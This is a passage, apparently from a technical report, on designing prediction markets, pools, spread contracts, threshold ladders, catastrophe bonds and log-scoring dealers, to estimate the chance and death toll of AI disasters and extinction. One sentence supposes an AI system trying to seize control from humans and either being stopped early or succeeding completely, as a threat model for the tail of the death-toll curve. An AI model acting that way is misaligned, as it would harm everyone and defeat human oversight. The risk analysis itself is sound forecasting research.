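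In a large pool, the error can be enormous. If 100 such bettors split 60 to 40, the 20 extra bets imply odds of about a million to one against the minority outcome, which still has 40% of the money. That calculation assumes the bettors err independently. Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider bettors who all rely on the same information, which may itself be wrong. If that information is right 90% of the time, the minority outcome has about a 10% chance, still far below 40%. Forecasters of AI disasters read many of the same reports, so they probably share many of their errors. Most of the model's formal results assume equally likely outcomes, so the model is a poor basis for correcting the "yes" share on Event A.

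Late betting is unlikely to be the only cause of the bias. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) also finds losses on longshots at Polymarket, where traders know the price when they buy. The losses appear under two of the paper's three ways of averaging.

### Laboratory pools

Plott, Wit and Yang (2003), in *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices*, tested whether pools combine information scattered among bettors. They found that the pools did so in both a simple and a more complex setting, though bluffing and waiting interfered. In the complex setting, the model that best fitted the odds assumed that people used only their own private information, which is surprising if the pool was combining everyone's.

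The original data were lost, so Kálovcová and Ortmann (2009), in *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*, repeated the complex design with 109 students over 144 rounds. In each round the computer chose one of six equally likely letters as the winner. Each student privately saw three random draws from an urn with five copies of the winning letter and two of each other letter, and then bet. They compared the final odds with the probabilities implied by everyone's clues together, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The pool's distance was 0.495, compared with 0.634 for the average of the students' private beliefs and 0.380 for the most accurate single belief, though nobody could know in advance whose that would be. Individual bets showed that students used the odds as well as their own clues, and relied on the odds more in later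 rounds. Two different ways of betting can lead to the same final odds, which would explain the earlier puzzle.

The favourite drew 51.7% of the money on average and won 66.0% of the time. The least popular letter drew 4.6% and won 1.4% of the time (two rounds out of 144). The gap is in the direction of the longshot bias but is not statistically significant. The experimenters also had to give people incentives to bet. The original study added money to the pool and confiscated whatever participants didn't stake, while the replication took a quarter of any unstaked money. In pilot sessions, students staked 78% of their money with a bonus in the pool and 64% without one. An unsubsidised pool on Event A may not do as well.

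Asking bettors to state probabilities as well as bet may improve a pool's odds. *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets* (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) reports an experiment in which groups of eight bet in sequence over twenty rounds. The longshot bias appeared when participants only bet, and also when separate observers stated the probabilities. When the bettors stated probabilities themselves, the bias disappeared and the pool combined their information better. This step would cost little to add to any pool, and the sponsor would have the stated probabilities even if the odds were useless.

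### The Economic Derivatives auctions

Pools have also worked for professional traders. In October 2002 Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank began auctioning options on economic statistics, such as the monthly change in US payrolls, under the name Economic Derivatives. Each option paid $1 if the published figure was above, or below, a given level, and an auction typically offered 10 to 20 levels. Unlike racetrack bettors, traders could name the worst price they would accept. Auctions usually lasted an hour, and most took place on the morning the figure came out.

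Gürkaynak and Wolfers (2007), in *Macroeconomic Derivatives*, studied 153 of these auctions, held up to July 2005. Measured in standard deviations of earlier survey errors, the market's average error was 0.680, against 0.719 for a survey of about 30 forecasters. The difference was not statistically significant, and the traders had up to a week's more news. But the survey's forecast added nothing useful to the market's. Gürkaynak and Wolfers also sorted 2,235 options into 20 price groups, and the options in each group paid off about as often as their prices implied.

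The conditions were much easier than they would be for Event A. Traders had their money back within hours, and the outcomes barely changed anyone's wealth, since even a one-standard-deviation payroll surprise moved the US stock market by only 0.37%. A dollar of payout was therefore worth nearly the same to traders whatever the payroll number. Gürkaynak and Wolfers estimate that even quite risk-averse investors would raise the price of an extreme payroll option only from 2.5 to 2.6 cents.

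The auctions also provide little evidence about very small probabilities. If traders had priced one option in each of the 153 auctions at 1 cent, and 1% had been exactly right, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none of those options paid out. The banks charged one cent per $1 option, capped at a tenth of the option's price, so a trader certain that an event would not happen could not profit by betting against it once the price of "yes" had fallen to a cent.

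### Pennock's dynamic pool

Pennock's dynamic pari-mutuel market is designed to reward early bets. Bettors buy shares in an outcome, and the share price rises as more money is bet on that outcome. In one version, winners get their stakes back and divide the losers' money equally per share. The price of a "yes" share always equals the profit each "no" share would earn if betting closed now and "no" won.

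Suppose bettors have paid $100 for 10,000 "yes" shares and $9,900 for 10,000 "no" shares. A new "yes" share costs $100/10,000, or 1 cent, and would win $9,900/10,000, or 99 cents, on top of its refund, so the implied probability is 1%. If someone now spends $100 on "yes", they get about 6,900 shares. The price doubles to 2 cents, the implied probability rises to 3.3%, and the winnings on every "yes" share, including those bought earlier, fall from 99 cents to 58 cents.

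Early buyers get more shares for their money and can sell them if they find a buyer. But nobody knows what a share will pay until betting closes, so traders have to guess how much more money will arrive. Reading a probability from the prices requires assuming that the current payoff is the best guess of the final one, which Pennock thought plausible but could not prove. In another version, which pools all the money without refunds, someone can back the right outcome and still lose money if the price falls sharply after they buy.

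The operator must also put a little money on both sides at the start, which is the most it can lose. The main alternative is a dealer that uses a scoring rule, which fixes each trader's payoffs at the time of the trade but exposes the sponsor to a limited loss. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (Agrawal, Delage and colleagues, 2009) treats these designs within a single framework.

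### Using a pool for Event A or Event B

The strongest argument for using a pool for Event A is that it pays out only money it has already collected, so no dealer can go bankrupt by selling cheap "yes" contracts before a disaster. The sponsor doesn't have to pay a subsidy, although there may be few bets without one. The money still has to survive the disaster, so the operator should spread it across several banks and countries.

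A pool can also cover many outcomes, such as death tolls in several bands. Bettors don't need to find someone to take the other side of each bet, because money on any band helps pay the winners of the others. Lange and Economides (2005) show that a pool with price limits and bundled outcomes still has a single set of equilibrium prices. But adding bands does not remove the takeout floor. With a 2% takeout, all the disaster bands together could hold 2% of the money before anyone had a reason to bet on "no disaster".

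In a pool on Event B, anyone who bet "yes" would be giving money to the "no" bettors. Without "yes" bets, a "no" bet would return less than its stake, so people interested only in money would stay away. If campaigners bet $1,000 on "yes" to make a point, "no" would become profitable for everyone, including people who think extinction is likely, because their payout weight is zero. They would keep betting "no" until the "yes" share fell to the takeout, so a pool with a 2% fee would show about 2% whatever the bettors believed.

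## Spread contracts and ladders of thresholds

A pool on Event A gives the sponsor one number, the share of the money on "yes". A sponsor may also want to know how deadly a disaster people expect. Different contracts on the death toll reveal different statistics about that expectation, and *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes three types of contract.

| Contract | What it pays | What trading moves | What it reveals |
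|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | $1 if the death toll passes a fixed threshold | The price | The probability of passing the threshold |
| Index | An amount proportional to the death toll | The price | The mean death toll |
| Spread | $2 for each $1 staked if the death toll ends above the cutoff | The cutoff | The median death toll |

A spread contract fixes the odds and lets the cutoff move. At even money, betting "over" makes sense only for someone who thinks the death toll is more likely than not to exceed the cutoff. Those bettors push the cutoff up and people who think the opposite push it down, until it settles at the median of the market's forecast, where the two sides are priced as equally likely. American football point spreads work the same way, with bets on whether a team will win by more than a certain number of points.

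"Spread" has other uses. In British financial spread betting, customers stake an amount per point, so their winnings and losses grow with the distance between the quoted level and the result. A spread contract, by contrast, pays a fixed sum however far the result ends above the cutoff. Option traders use "spread" for buying an option at one price level and selling another at a higher level.

The price of an index contract on the number of deaths should estimate the expected toll, but no seller could honour such a contract. At $1 per thousand deaths, a disaster that killed half the world's population would cost the seller $4 million per contract. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest adding an index contract on the square of the quantity, so that the two prices together give the standard deviation. For death tolls, squaring would make the promised payments for the largest disasters even less credible.

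### Even-money bets on deaths

Suppose a spread contract covers the death toll of the deadliest AI-caused disaster that begins before 2036. If the 31% estimate from the LEAP medians for an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is about right, "under" is the better side of an even-money bet at any cutoff of 50 deaths or more. Traders would therefore push the cutoff down to a handful of deaths or to zero. It would stay there whether Event A had a 0.1% or a 10% chance, because the cutoff settles at the median, which doesn't depend on how bad the worst outcomes are.

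A sponsor could raise the median by counting every death with some connection to AI. The cutoff would then mostly track events such as self-driving car accidents, which also provide no evidence about Event A.

### Odds of a hundred to one

Changing a spread contract's odds changes which percentile its cutoff estimates. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of a contract that costs $4 and pays $5, whose cutoff ends up where traders think a win is 80% likely. That cutoff is the 80th percentile if the contract pays when the quantity ends below it, and the 20th if the contract pays when the quantity ends above it.

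Rare disasters require much longer odds. Suppose a contract costs $1 and pays $100 if the death toll ends above the cutoff. If the chance of that is *P*, the buyer's expected profit is 100*P* − 1 dollars, which is zero when *P* is 1%. The cutoff therefore settles where the market's estimate of *P* is 1%, which is the 99th percentile of its forecast for the death toll. A cutoff of 100,000 deaths would imply a market probability of about 1% for Event A. A contract that costs $1 and pays $1,000 would reveal the 99.9th percentile.

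For each $1 bet on "over", someone else must put up $99, and gains $1 if the death toll stays at or below the cutoff. If people want to bet $10,000 on "over", others must lock up $990,000 until 2036 for a total profit of about 1%. If the operator holds the stakes for nine years without paying interest, nobody should accept, because at a 5% discount rate the $100 they would get back is worth only $64 today. Paying interest solves the problem only if the rate almost matches what the trader could earn elsewhere. If the trader could earn 5% elsewhere, a shortfall of 0.12 percentage points a year would use up the entire profit.

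A winner-take-all contract priced at 1 cent also makes sellers tie up 99 cents for every cent that buyers put on "yes", so the small probability causes this problem whatever the format. An exchange could ask sellers to deposit less than the full amount, but a disaster that triggered the payout might also bankrupt them.

Each change in the cutoff also creates a new contract, which splits trading further in a market that will probably be thin anyway. Someone who bets "over 50,000" this year and "under 80,000" next year wins both bets if the death toll ends between those numbers, so the operator can't cancel one against the other, as it could with opposite trades in the same winner-take-all contract.

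### A ladder of thresholds

A threshold ladder avoids this by offering several winner-take-all contracts at fixed death tolls. Suppose the prices are 4% at 1,000 deaths, 2% at 10,000 and 1% at 100,000. Buying the 1,000 contract and selling the 10,000 contract creates a bet, priced at 2%, that pays only if the death toll falls between those levels. A higher threshold can't stay more expensive than a lower one for long, because traders could buy the lower, sell the higher and never lose.

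The Economic Derivatives auctions were ladders of this kind. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared the average forecast error implied by the first year's prices with the actual average error. For monthly payrolls, the prices implied an average error of 65,700 jobs, and the actual average was 72,200. The implied error was also too small for retail sales (0.34 points against an actual 0.46), but too large for an index of manufacturing confidence (1.58 against 1.07). The ladders therefore gave roughly the right amount of uncertainty, at least for ordinary months.

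In the example, the price halves each time the death toll rises tenfold. This is a power law, which means that the chance of passing a threshold *s* is proportional to *s* raised to a negative power:

P(deaths > *s*) = 1% × (*s*/100,000)^−α

Here α is about 0.30, because 10^−0.30 is about one half. Eight billion deaths is 80,000 times the highest threshold, or 4.9 tenfold steps above it. Halving 1% that many times gives about 0.03%.

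A spread contract uses the same curve but fixes the probability and finds the death toll, which makes its result much less stable. On this curve, anything that doubles the price of a rung moves the 99th percentile by a factor of ten. Distortions from the payout weight, λ, are magnified in the same way. If traders believe the 99th percentile is 100,000 deaths and their λ is 2, the cutoff on the hundred-to-one contract settles at almost a million deaths, where the true chance is about 0.5%. If their λ is 0.5, it settles at about 10,000.

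### From 100,000 deaths to eight billion

The 0.03% figure depends on the assumptions that the three prices are accurate, that the same power law continues for almost five more tenfold steps, and that a disaster severe enough to kill eight billion people would kill everyone.

Small errors in the prices greatly change the extrapolated probability. Suppose the curve runs through the rungs at 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, and the top rung is priced at 1%. If the true probability at that rung is 0.5%, the extrapolated chance of eight billion deaths falls to 0.003%. If it is 1.5%, the chance rises to 0.14%. An error of half a percentage point either way therefore gives a 44-fold range, and longshot bias could easily cause an error of that size at any rung.

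The evidence on power laws is better for older kinds of disaster. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson 2007) collects published estimates of α for deaths. If the chance of passing 100,000 deaths is 1%, these estimates imply very different chances of reaching eight billion.

| Disaster type | α for deaths | Extrapolated chance of eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Plagues (measles and whooping cough) | 0.26 | 0.05% |
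| Wars and earthquakes | 0.41 | 0.01% |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 0.001% |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 0.0000001% |

The example ladder's exponent falls between those for plagues and wars. An AI disaster could resemble any of the four, or none. Hanson warns that these exponents are known to hold only within the range of past events, and that researchers dispute how widely power laws apply.

The end of the curve is also uncertain because people may vary in how well they can withstand a disaster. Hanson took a curve roughly fitted to war deaths and extended it in two ways. If everyone dies whenever the severity exceeds the size of the population, the chance of extinction is about one in a thousand each year. If people vary a lot, killing the last survivors takes a far stronger event, and the chance of killing everyone is below one in three million. Hanson uses this second case to argue for refuges.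 Applied to the example ladder, it gives about a 0.0005% chance that fewer than 5,000 people survive, about one-seventieth of the chance from the simple extrapolation.

Extinction caused by AI may not lie on the curve. Epidemics and wars usually start small and grow through many intermediate sizes. A system that tried to take control from humans might instead be stopped early, with few deaths, or succeed completely. In that case eight billion deaths could be nearly as likely as one million. The curve could also overstate the risk if the first 10,000 deaths led governments to shut the systems down.

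The market can't settle this question, because extinction has a payout weight of zero and so drops out of the price of every rung. Someone who sees a 0.5% chance of a survivable disaster with more than 100,000 deaths would value the 100,000 contract at 0.50 cents if they put Event B at 0.1%, and at 0.56 cents (0.5% divided by the 90% chance of survival) if they put it at 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. Event B would count as passing the threshold, so the true probability of passing it is at least as high as the probability of Event B, but the price can be lower. The 0.03% therefore describes how survivable disasters scale and is not the market's estimate of extinction risk.

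### Catastrophe bonds as contracts on a layer of losses

An index contract on deaths fails because the seller's losses have almost no limit. Insurers handle this problem by dividing losses into layers, each with a lower and an upper limit. Like an option spread, a contract on a layer pays nothing below the lower limit, the full amount above the upper limit, and a proportional amount in between. The contract's expected payout, as a share of the maximum, is the probability that losses exceed a given level, averaged over all levels in the layer. It therefore works like a ladder of contracts on many closely spaced thresholds.

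Catastrophe bonds are the main market in such layers. Investors pay the bond's full value at the start, and the issuer holds it in safe assets. The investors receive the interest on those assets plus an annual payment from the insurer, which the industry also calls a spread. If losses from a hurricane, for example, pass the lower limit, the insurer receives some of the investors' money, or all of it if losses reach the upper limit.

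*Arthur Re Ltd*, from the trade publication Artemis, describes a bond whose investors start to lose money when a year's counted losses reach $240 million and lose everything at $365 million. The chance of any loss to investors was 4.6%, and the expected loss was 3.29% of their money. The expected loss is lower because investors would lose only part of their money in many of the years when they lose any. They were offered between 7.25% and 8%, more than twice the expected loss.

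That gap is typical. Bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026 paid an average spread of 6.63%, 2.29 times the expected loss and 3.74 percentage points above it (Artemis, *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report*, 2026). At the end of August, the whole market had a spread of 5.05% and an expected loss of 2.50% (Artemis, *Catastrophe bond market coupon falls 4.5% in August*, 2026). Spreads had fallen further by early November (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, 2026).

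Reading these spreads as expected losses would overstate the risk about twofold. Dividing them by two would not reliably correct this, because the ratio of spread to expected loss changes with investors' appetite. That ratio averaged 4.82 for bonds issued in the second quarter of 2023, more than double the figure three years later.

The distortion is also greatest for the rarest events. Artemis found that some 2026 bonds with a low expected loss paid more than ten times that loss. The quarter's lowest expected loss was 0.13% and its lowest spread was 1.95%, so the bond with the lowest expected loss must have paid at least 15 times that loss. Investors seem to want about 2% a year to put any money at risk. If so, layers with a one in a thousand and a one in ten thousand chance of loss could sell at nearly the same price. Only 6% of the quarter's issuance had an expected loss below 1%, so there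 is little evidence in this range.

Comparing price with risk also requires an independent estimate of the risk. For hurricanes and earthquakes, modelling firms simulate thousands of possible years from long historical records, and part of the premium probably compensates investors for the chance that the model is wrong. Nobody has an equivalent model for AI disasters. If a bond on Event A paid a premium of 2% a year, the expected annual loss would be 1% if the premium were twice the expected loss, and 0.13% if it were 15 times. That range covers most of the probabilities a sponsor would want to tell apart.

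Catastrophe bonds show that people will bet against disasters on a large scale. Investors had $65.6 billion in them at the end of June 2026. They accept having their money locked up because it earns a normal return on top of the payment for taking the risk. At the end of August, the total yield was 8.87%, of which 3.81 points came from the safe assets that hold the money. A hundred-to-one contract would also need to pay a normal return on the locked-up money.

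### Probabilities and expected harm

Suppose one forecaster sees a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 200,000 people, and another sees a 0.5% chance of one that kills two billion. The first would pay twice as much for a contract on Event A, but expects 2,000 deaths while the second expects ten million. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, has long made this gap central to his case against forecasting tournaments. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019), he argues that probability forecasts and harm behave similarly when outcomes follow a bell curve, which may be why psychologists came to treat them as interchangeable. They diverge when the distribution has fat tails, meaning very large events are common enough to dominate the total. In his book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he applies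 the same point to options: fattening the tails lowers the value of a bet that pays a fixed sum above some level, and raises the value of an ordinary option, which pays more the further the price goes.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula for the gap. Write *P*ₓ for the chance that the death toll exceeds *x*. The expected number of deaths, counting only disasters above a threshold *K*, is

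*K* × *P*ₖ + the sum of *P*ₓ over every level *x* above *K*

A single rung of a ladder gives only the first term, which in the example is 100,000 × 1% = 1,000 expected deaths. At the same 1% price for the 100,000 contract, the second term is about 3.8 million if the ladder's power law continues up to eight billion, but about 2,500 if AI disasters instead follow the exponent for terrorist attacks.

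Taleb and colleagues also show that a small error in a probability can produce an unlimited error in the size of the corresponding event. They conclude that a good record of forecasting probabilities is no evidence of skill at judging harm.

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), a reply to an earlier paper by Taleb and two co-authors, mainly argues that policymakers can't avoid probabilities. They can't prepare for every threat, so they have to decide which ones justify an alarm, and that decision depends on how likely each threat seems, even if nobody writes down a number. It asks what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. Better forecasts also reduce false alarms. In the paper's illustration, based on tournament results, ordinary forecasters who catch half of the real threats raise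 a false alarm in 31% of the other cases, compared with 16% for superforecasters.

Those tournaments asked about events that their designers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and that judging extreme risks calls for full probability distributions instead of single probabilities. In their 2023 response, Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

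The defence works when a decision-maker already has a trigger. A regulator that has committed to halting a model's release when the chance of Event A passes 0.5% needs only the probability. But choosing the trigger requires an estimate of how bad a disaster above the threshold would be. In the example, the average death toll if Event A happens is about 350,000 with the terrorism exponent and 380 million with the ladder's exponent. A regulator that cares only about expected deaths and would act at a 1% chance in the milder case should act at about 0.001% in the more severe one. Taleb's objection therefore applies more to choosing the trigger than to using it.

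Adding rungs would help, because the second term of the formula is a ladder with a rung at every level. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen mention this way of splitting a quantity into yes-or-no markets in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), but warn that probabilities in a fat tail may be hard to elicit. In the example, disasters that kill more than a billion people account for 93% of the expected deaths, but a contract on a billion deaths would have a fair price of only 0.06%.

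A sponsor can avoid such a small number by asking how likely a disaster is to kill more than a billion people, given that it kills at least 100,000. The example ladder implies about 6%, a probability people can discuss sensibly, and the terrorism exponent implies about one in 400,000. Nobody could score the answer unless Event A happened, but it would show which of the two curves a forecaster had in mind.

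## Markets run on a scoring rule

A contract on Event A needs a seller, and few people want to tie up 99 cents to earn one cent. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market, described in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007), in which an automated dealer trades with anyone at any time, so traders never have to find a seller. A sponsor covers the dealer's losses. The market always shows a current forecast, and anyone can replace it with their own by agreeing to pay the score that the old forecast earns in exchange for the score that the new one earns.

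Suppose the market on Event A starts at 0.1%, and the dealer uses the log score multiplied by $1,000. Three people trade in turn.

| Trade | If Event A happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana moves the forecast from 0.1% to 1% | +$2,303 | −$9.05 |
| Ben moves it from 1% to 0.5% | −$693 | +$5.04 |
| Cleo moves it from 0.5% to 2% | +$1,386 | −$15.19 |
| All three together | +$2,996 | −$19.20 |

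One person who moved the forecast straight from 0.1% to 2% would have received the amounts in the last row. Ben pays the score that Ana receives, and Cleo pays the score that Ben receives, so those payments cancel. However many people trade, the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last forecasts. If it paid 50 forecasters separately by the same rule, it could owe 50 times as much.

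The market also works with a single participant, who faces a proper scoring rule. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the mechanism as an automated dealer when there are many traders and a simple scoring rule when there are few.

### The dealer's prices and losses

Most traders would rather buy shares than replace forecasts, and the two are equivalent. The dealer sells "yes" and "no" shares, each of which pays $1 if it turns out to be right. Let *Y* and *N* be the numbers of each outstanding, including any the operator adds at the start to set the opening price. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the cost function for the log rule, which tracks how much traders have paid in total:

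*C* = *b* log(e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*))

A trade costs the value of *C* after it minus the value before. The price of a "yes" share is the slope of *C* in *Y*:

price = e^(*Y*/*b*) / (e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*))

The odds implied by this price are e^((*Y* − *N*)/*b*), so buying *b* "yes" shares always multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Ana's trade multiplies the odds by 10.09, which takes 2,312 shares when *b* is $1,000. The shares cost her $9.05 in total. If Event A happens, she collects $2,312, for a profit of $2,303, the same as under the scoring description.

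The liquidity parameter, *b*, controls how far trades move the price. If it is too small, a few shares move the price a long way, and if it is too large, even heavy trading barely moves it. Chen and Pennock call choosing *b* "more art than science". They also describe a variant where *b* grows as people trade, but its prices can add up to more than $1. The excess works like a fee and brings back the floor that a takeout creates in a pari-mutuel pool.

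The dealer loses most when traders push the price of the actual outcome all the way to $1. With a starting price of *q*₀ on an event that then happens, the loss is

*b* log(1/*q*₀)

If the market starts at 0.1%, the dealer can lose at most about 6.9*b* if the event happens. When *b* is $1,000, that maximum is $6,908, compared with $1.00 if the event doesn't happen.

Hanson shows that a sponsor's expected cost is lowest if the market starts at the sponsor's own belief. If a sponsor believes the probability of disaster is 0.1%, is right, and traders eventually become certain of the outcome, the expected cost is $7.91. The sponsor still has to keep $6,908 somewhere that would survive the disaster, to cover its maximum loss. A sponsor might prefer to start at 50% to avoid influencing anyone. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the maximum loss from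 an even start over *n* outcomes as *b* log *n*, which is $693 for two outcomes. But if there were no disaster, the first person to move the price from 50% to 1% would collect $683 of that for information the sponsor almost certainly already had.

The same dealer can run a single market on death tolls, with a price for each band. A trader who buys "more than 100,000 deaths" buys every band above that level, so a higher threshold can never cost more than a lower one. Hanson proves that, under the log rule, a bet on one event given another leaves the probability of the second unchanged. A trader who knows only about severity could therefore raise the market's probability of a billion deaths, given a disaster, from 6% to 10% without changing the 1% probability of a disaster. Among rules for markets with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic ones have this property.

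### What a correction earns

If a trader believes *p* and the current price is *q*, moving the price to *p* earns an expected profit of

*b* × [*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

The bracket is the relative entropy between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far apart they are. The table gives the rewards for two corrections when *b* is $1,000 and the new price is right. The last column uses a quadratic rule, which pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error.

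| Correction | Log rule, if disaster | Log rule, if none | Log rule, expected | Quadratic rule, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | −$2,303 | +$9.05 | $6.74 | $0.08 |
| 0.1% to 1% | +$2,303 | −$9.05 | $14.07 | $0.08 |

The quadratic rule's expected reward is $1,000 times (*p* − *q*)², so it depends only on the size of the gap between *p* and *q*. It pays the same 8 cents for moving a question from 50% to 50.9%. The log rule pays 16 cents for that move, and 40 to 90 times as much for a gap of the same size near zero. In MacKay's formulas, the log rule's penalty for a small error is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 100 at a probability of 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. The same factor for the Brier score is always 2.

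To match the $14.07 with the quadratic rule, a sponsor would have to multiply the squared error by about $174,000 instead of $1,000, and it could lose nearly all of that in a disaster. That is 25 times the log dealer's maximum loss, so the log rule is a much cheaper way to reward work on small probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) compares proper scoring rules by how well they reward an expert for making a forecast more precise, and finds that the best rule depends on how the sponsor measures error. For Event A, the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters far more than the difference between 50% and 50.9%, which is another reason to prefer the log rule.

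Even the log rule doesn't pay much. The tournament participant who spent 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast would need $150 to earn $100 an hour. Paying that for the upward correction takes a *b* of about $10,700 and a reserve of about $74,000, and assumes the market was wrong by a factor of ten. Rewards shrink as the event gets rarer, so correcting 0.01% to a true 0.1% earns $1.40 with *b* at $1,000.

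The timing of the reward is also a problem. Someone who correctly raises the price to 1% loses $9.05 in 99 cases out of 100 and is rewarded only after a disaster. If a dollar after a disaster is worth less than 39% of its usual value to them (a payout weight, λ, below 0.39), raising the price all the way to 1% has negative expected value for them. With a λ of 0.1, they would do best to leave the price at about 0.1%.

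Lowering the price from 1% to 0.1% means paying $2,303 now for shares that pay $2,312 in 2036, a return of 0.4% over nine years. This makes sense only if the operator pays interest on the money, as with a hundred-to-one spread contract. Without interest, a trader can push the price back up to 1% for $9, but nobody has a reason to lower it again except people who bought "yes" and want to sell.

For Event B, λ is zero, so every trader does best by pushing the price towards zero. But from a starting price of 0.1%, all the traders together could earn only $1.00 by moving it there. Most people wouldn't bother, so the price would stay near the operator's starting value, which a visitor could easily mistake for the traders' opinion. A sponsor can avoid relying on the outcome by paying traders according to a later forecast, but that creates other problems.

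Like the buyer of a winner-take-all contract, a trader who raises the price of "yes" profits if the disaster happens. Chen and Pennock describe work by Shi, Conitzer and Guo on scoring rules that never reward a trader for harming the sponsor's interests. These rules cost more as the number of traders grows, because the sponsor must pay each trader enough to outweigh what they could gain by causing the bad outcome.

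### When traders do best to be honest

A trader who can trade only once faces a proper scoring rule, so they do best to move the price to exactly what they believe. A trader who can trade again might do better to wait, or to bluff by moving the price the wrong way and later profiting from the people they misled. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, found that whether traders are honest depends on how their information is related.

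In one case, the clues overlap. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a widely used system contains a hidden flaw that will cause Event A. Two testers each run their own test, which flags 90% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones. With *b* at $1,000, whoever trades first expects to earn $17.23 and whoever trades second expects $15.31, because the first result partly predicts the second, so both want to go first. Chen and colleagues prove that when clues are independent once the truth is fixed, as these are, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at their first opportunity. Their example is customers who each see whether a product breaks, which depends on the quality of its materials.

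In the other case, each clue is more useful when combined with the other. Suppose Event A will happen only if a model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards also fail. Each has an independent 10% chance, so the market again starts at 1%. An engineer knows about the capability and an auditor knows about the safeguards. The first to trade expects to earn $23.49 and the second $32.51. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains why: if the first trader bets honestly, the second effectively sees both clues. Both people therefore have a reason to wait, or to hide what they know. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium when the clues are independent and jointly determine the outcome, as with voters who each know their own vote. If trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

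The second case is worrying for AI disasters because a warning often matters only in combination with another, and the people who hold the warnings work in different organisations. But most forecasters' information fits neither case, so the theorems don't cover it. Forecasters read the same incident reports and evaluations, which makes their errors correlated even given the outcome. The theorems also assume that all traders know exactly how everyone's clues relate to each other and to the outcome, which is far from true here.

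Laboratory experiments by Jain and Sami, which Chen and Pennock describe, partly support the theory. When the experimenters fixed the order of trading, participants manipulated more if their clues were independent of each other than if the clues overlapped. When participants chose when to trade, as they would in a real market on Event A, the difference disappeared and the market combined their information less well.

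Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking *b* over time, so that waiting costs traders money. In their model, the price then converges exponentially fast on the forecast that uses everyone's information. But on a question that runs to 2036, traders would earn very little for new evidence that appeared in 2034, which may be the most important evidence. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) identify three conditions that are necessary and sufficient for honest trading in the standard market, and consider them too restrictive for real life. They design markets that don't need these conditions but have a larger worst-case loss, and show that the loss can't be made smaller without bringing the conditions back.

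Delay may do more harm than bluffing. Ostrovsky, whose work Chen and Pennock also summarise, found conditions under which the price eventually reflects all the traders' information, even if they hold it back at first. That is good enough for a market on an election, but a regulator who wants to act before Event A needs the engineer to trade now.

### Comparison with an order book

Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction markets, use order books, in which traders post offers to buy and sell and the exchange matches them. The exchange takes no risk, but nobody is obliged to post an offer. Chen and Pennock argue that rational traders who trade only to profit should not trade with each other, because anyone willing to take the other side probably knows something. A scoring-rule dealer's subsidy gives even a lone, well-informed trader a reason to take part.

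A gap between buying and selling prices has the same effect as a takeout. If "yes" costs 1 cent and "no" costs 99.9 cents, anyone who thinks the probability of Event A is between 0.1% and 1% does best not to trade.

Order books also make it harder to tell from profits who is accurate. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that if a trader sizes their bets by a formula derived from a proper scoring rule, their expected profit is

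score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is how much better the trader's forecast scores than the market price. The divergence is how far apart the two forecasts are, and the liquidity loss is what the trader loses because their own buying moves the price. With a scoring-rule dealer, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel, so the trader's profit depends only on the score gap. In an order book with plenty of offers, the liquidity loss can be tiny, and a trader can profit just by disagreeing with the market in the right direction.

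This happens easily when probabilities are small. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.5%, the market price is 1%, and a trader believes 0.01%. The trader's expected log score is worse than the market's, because 0.01% is too low by a factor of fifty and 1% is too high by only a factor of two. In a scoring-rule market with a scale of $1,000, the trader would lose $13 on average. In an order book deep enough that the price never moved, the same bet would earn $23 on average. A long record of profits from selling "yes" on rare disasters therefore shows that the price was too high, but not that the seller's own probability is reliable.

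The formula also gives different bet sizes under different scoring rules. Under the quadratic rule, a trader would bet the same amount on a fall from 1% to 0.1% as on a fall from 50% to 49.1%. Under the log rule, the first bet would be 64 times as large as the second. Gu and colleagues tested such strategies on thousands of forecasts by AI models and found that theirs was the only kind that reliably turned accuracy into profit.

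### Moving the price on purpose

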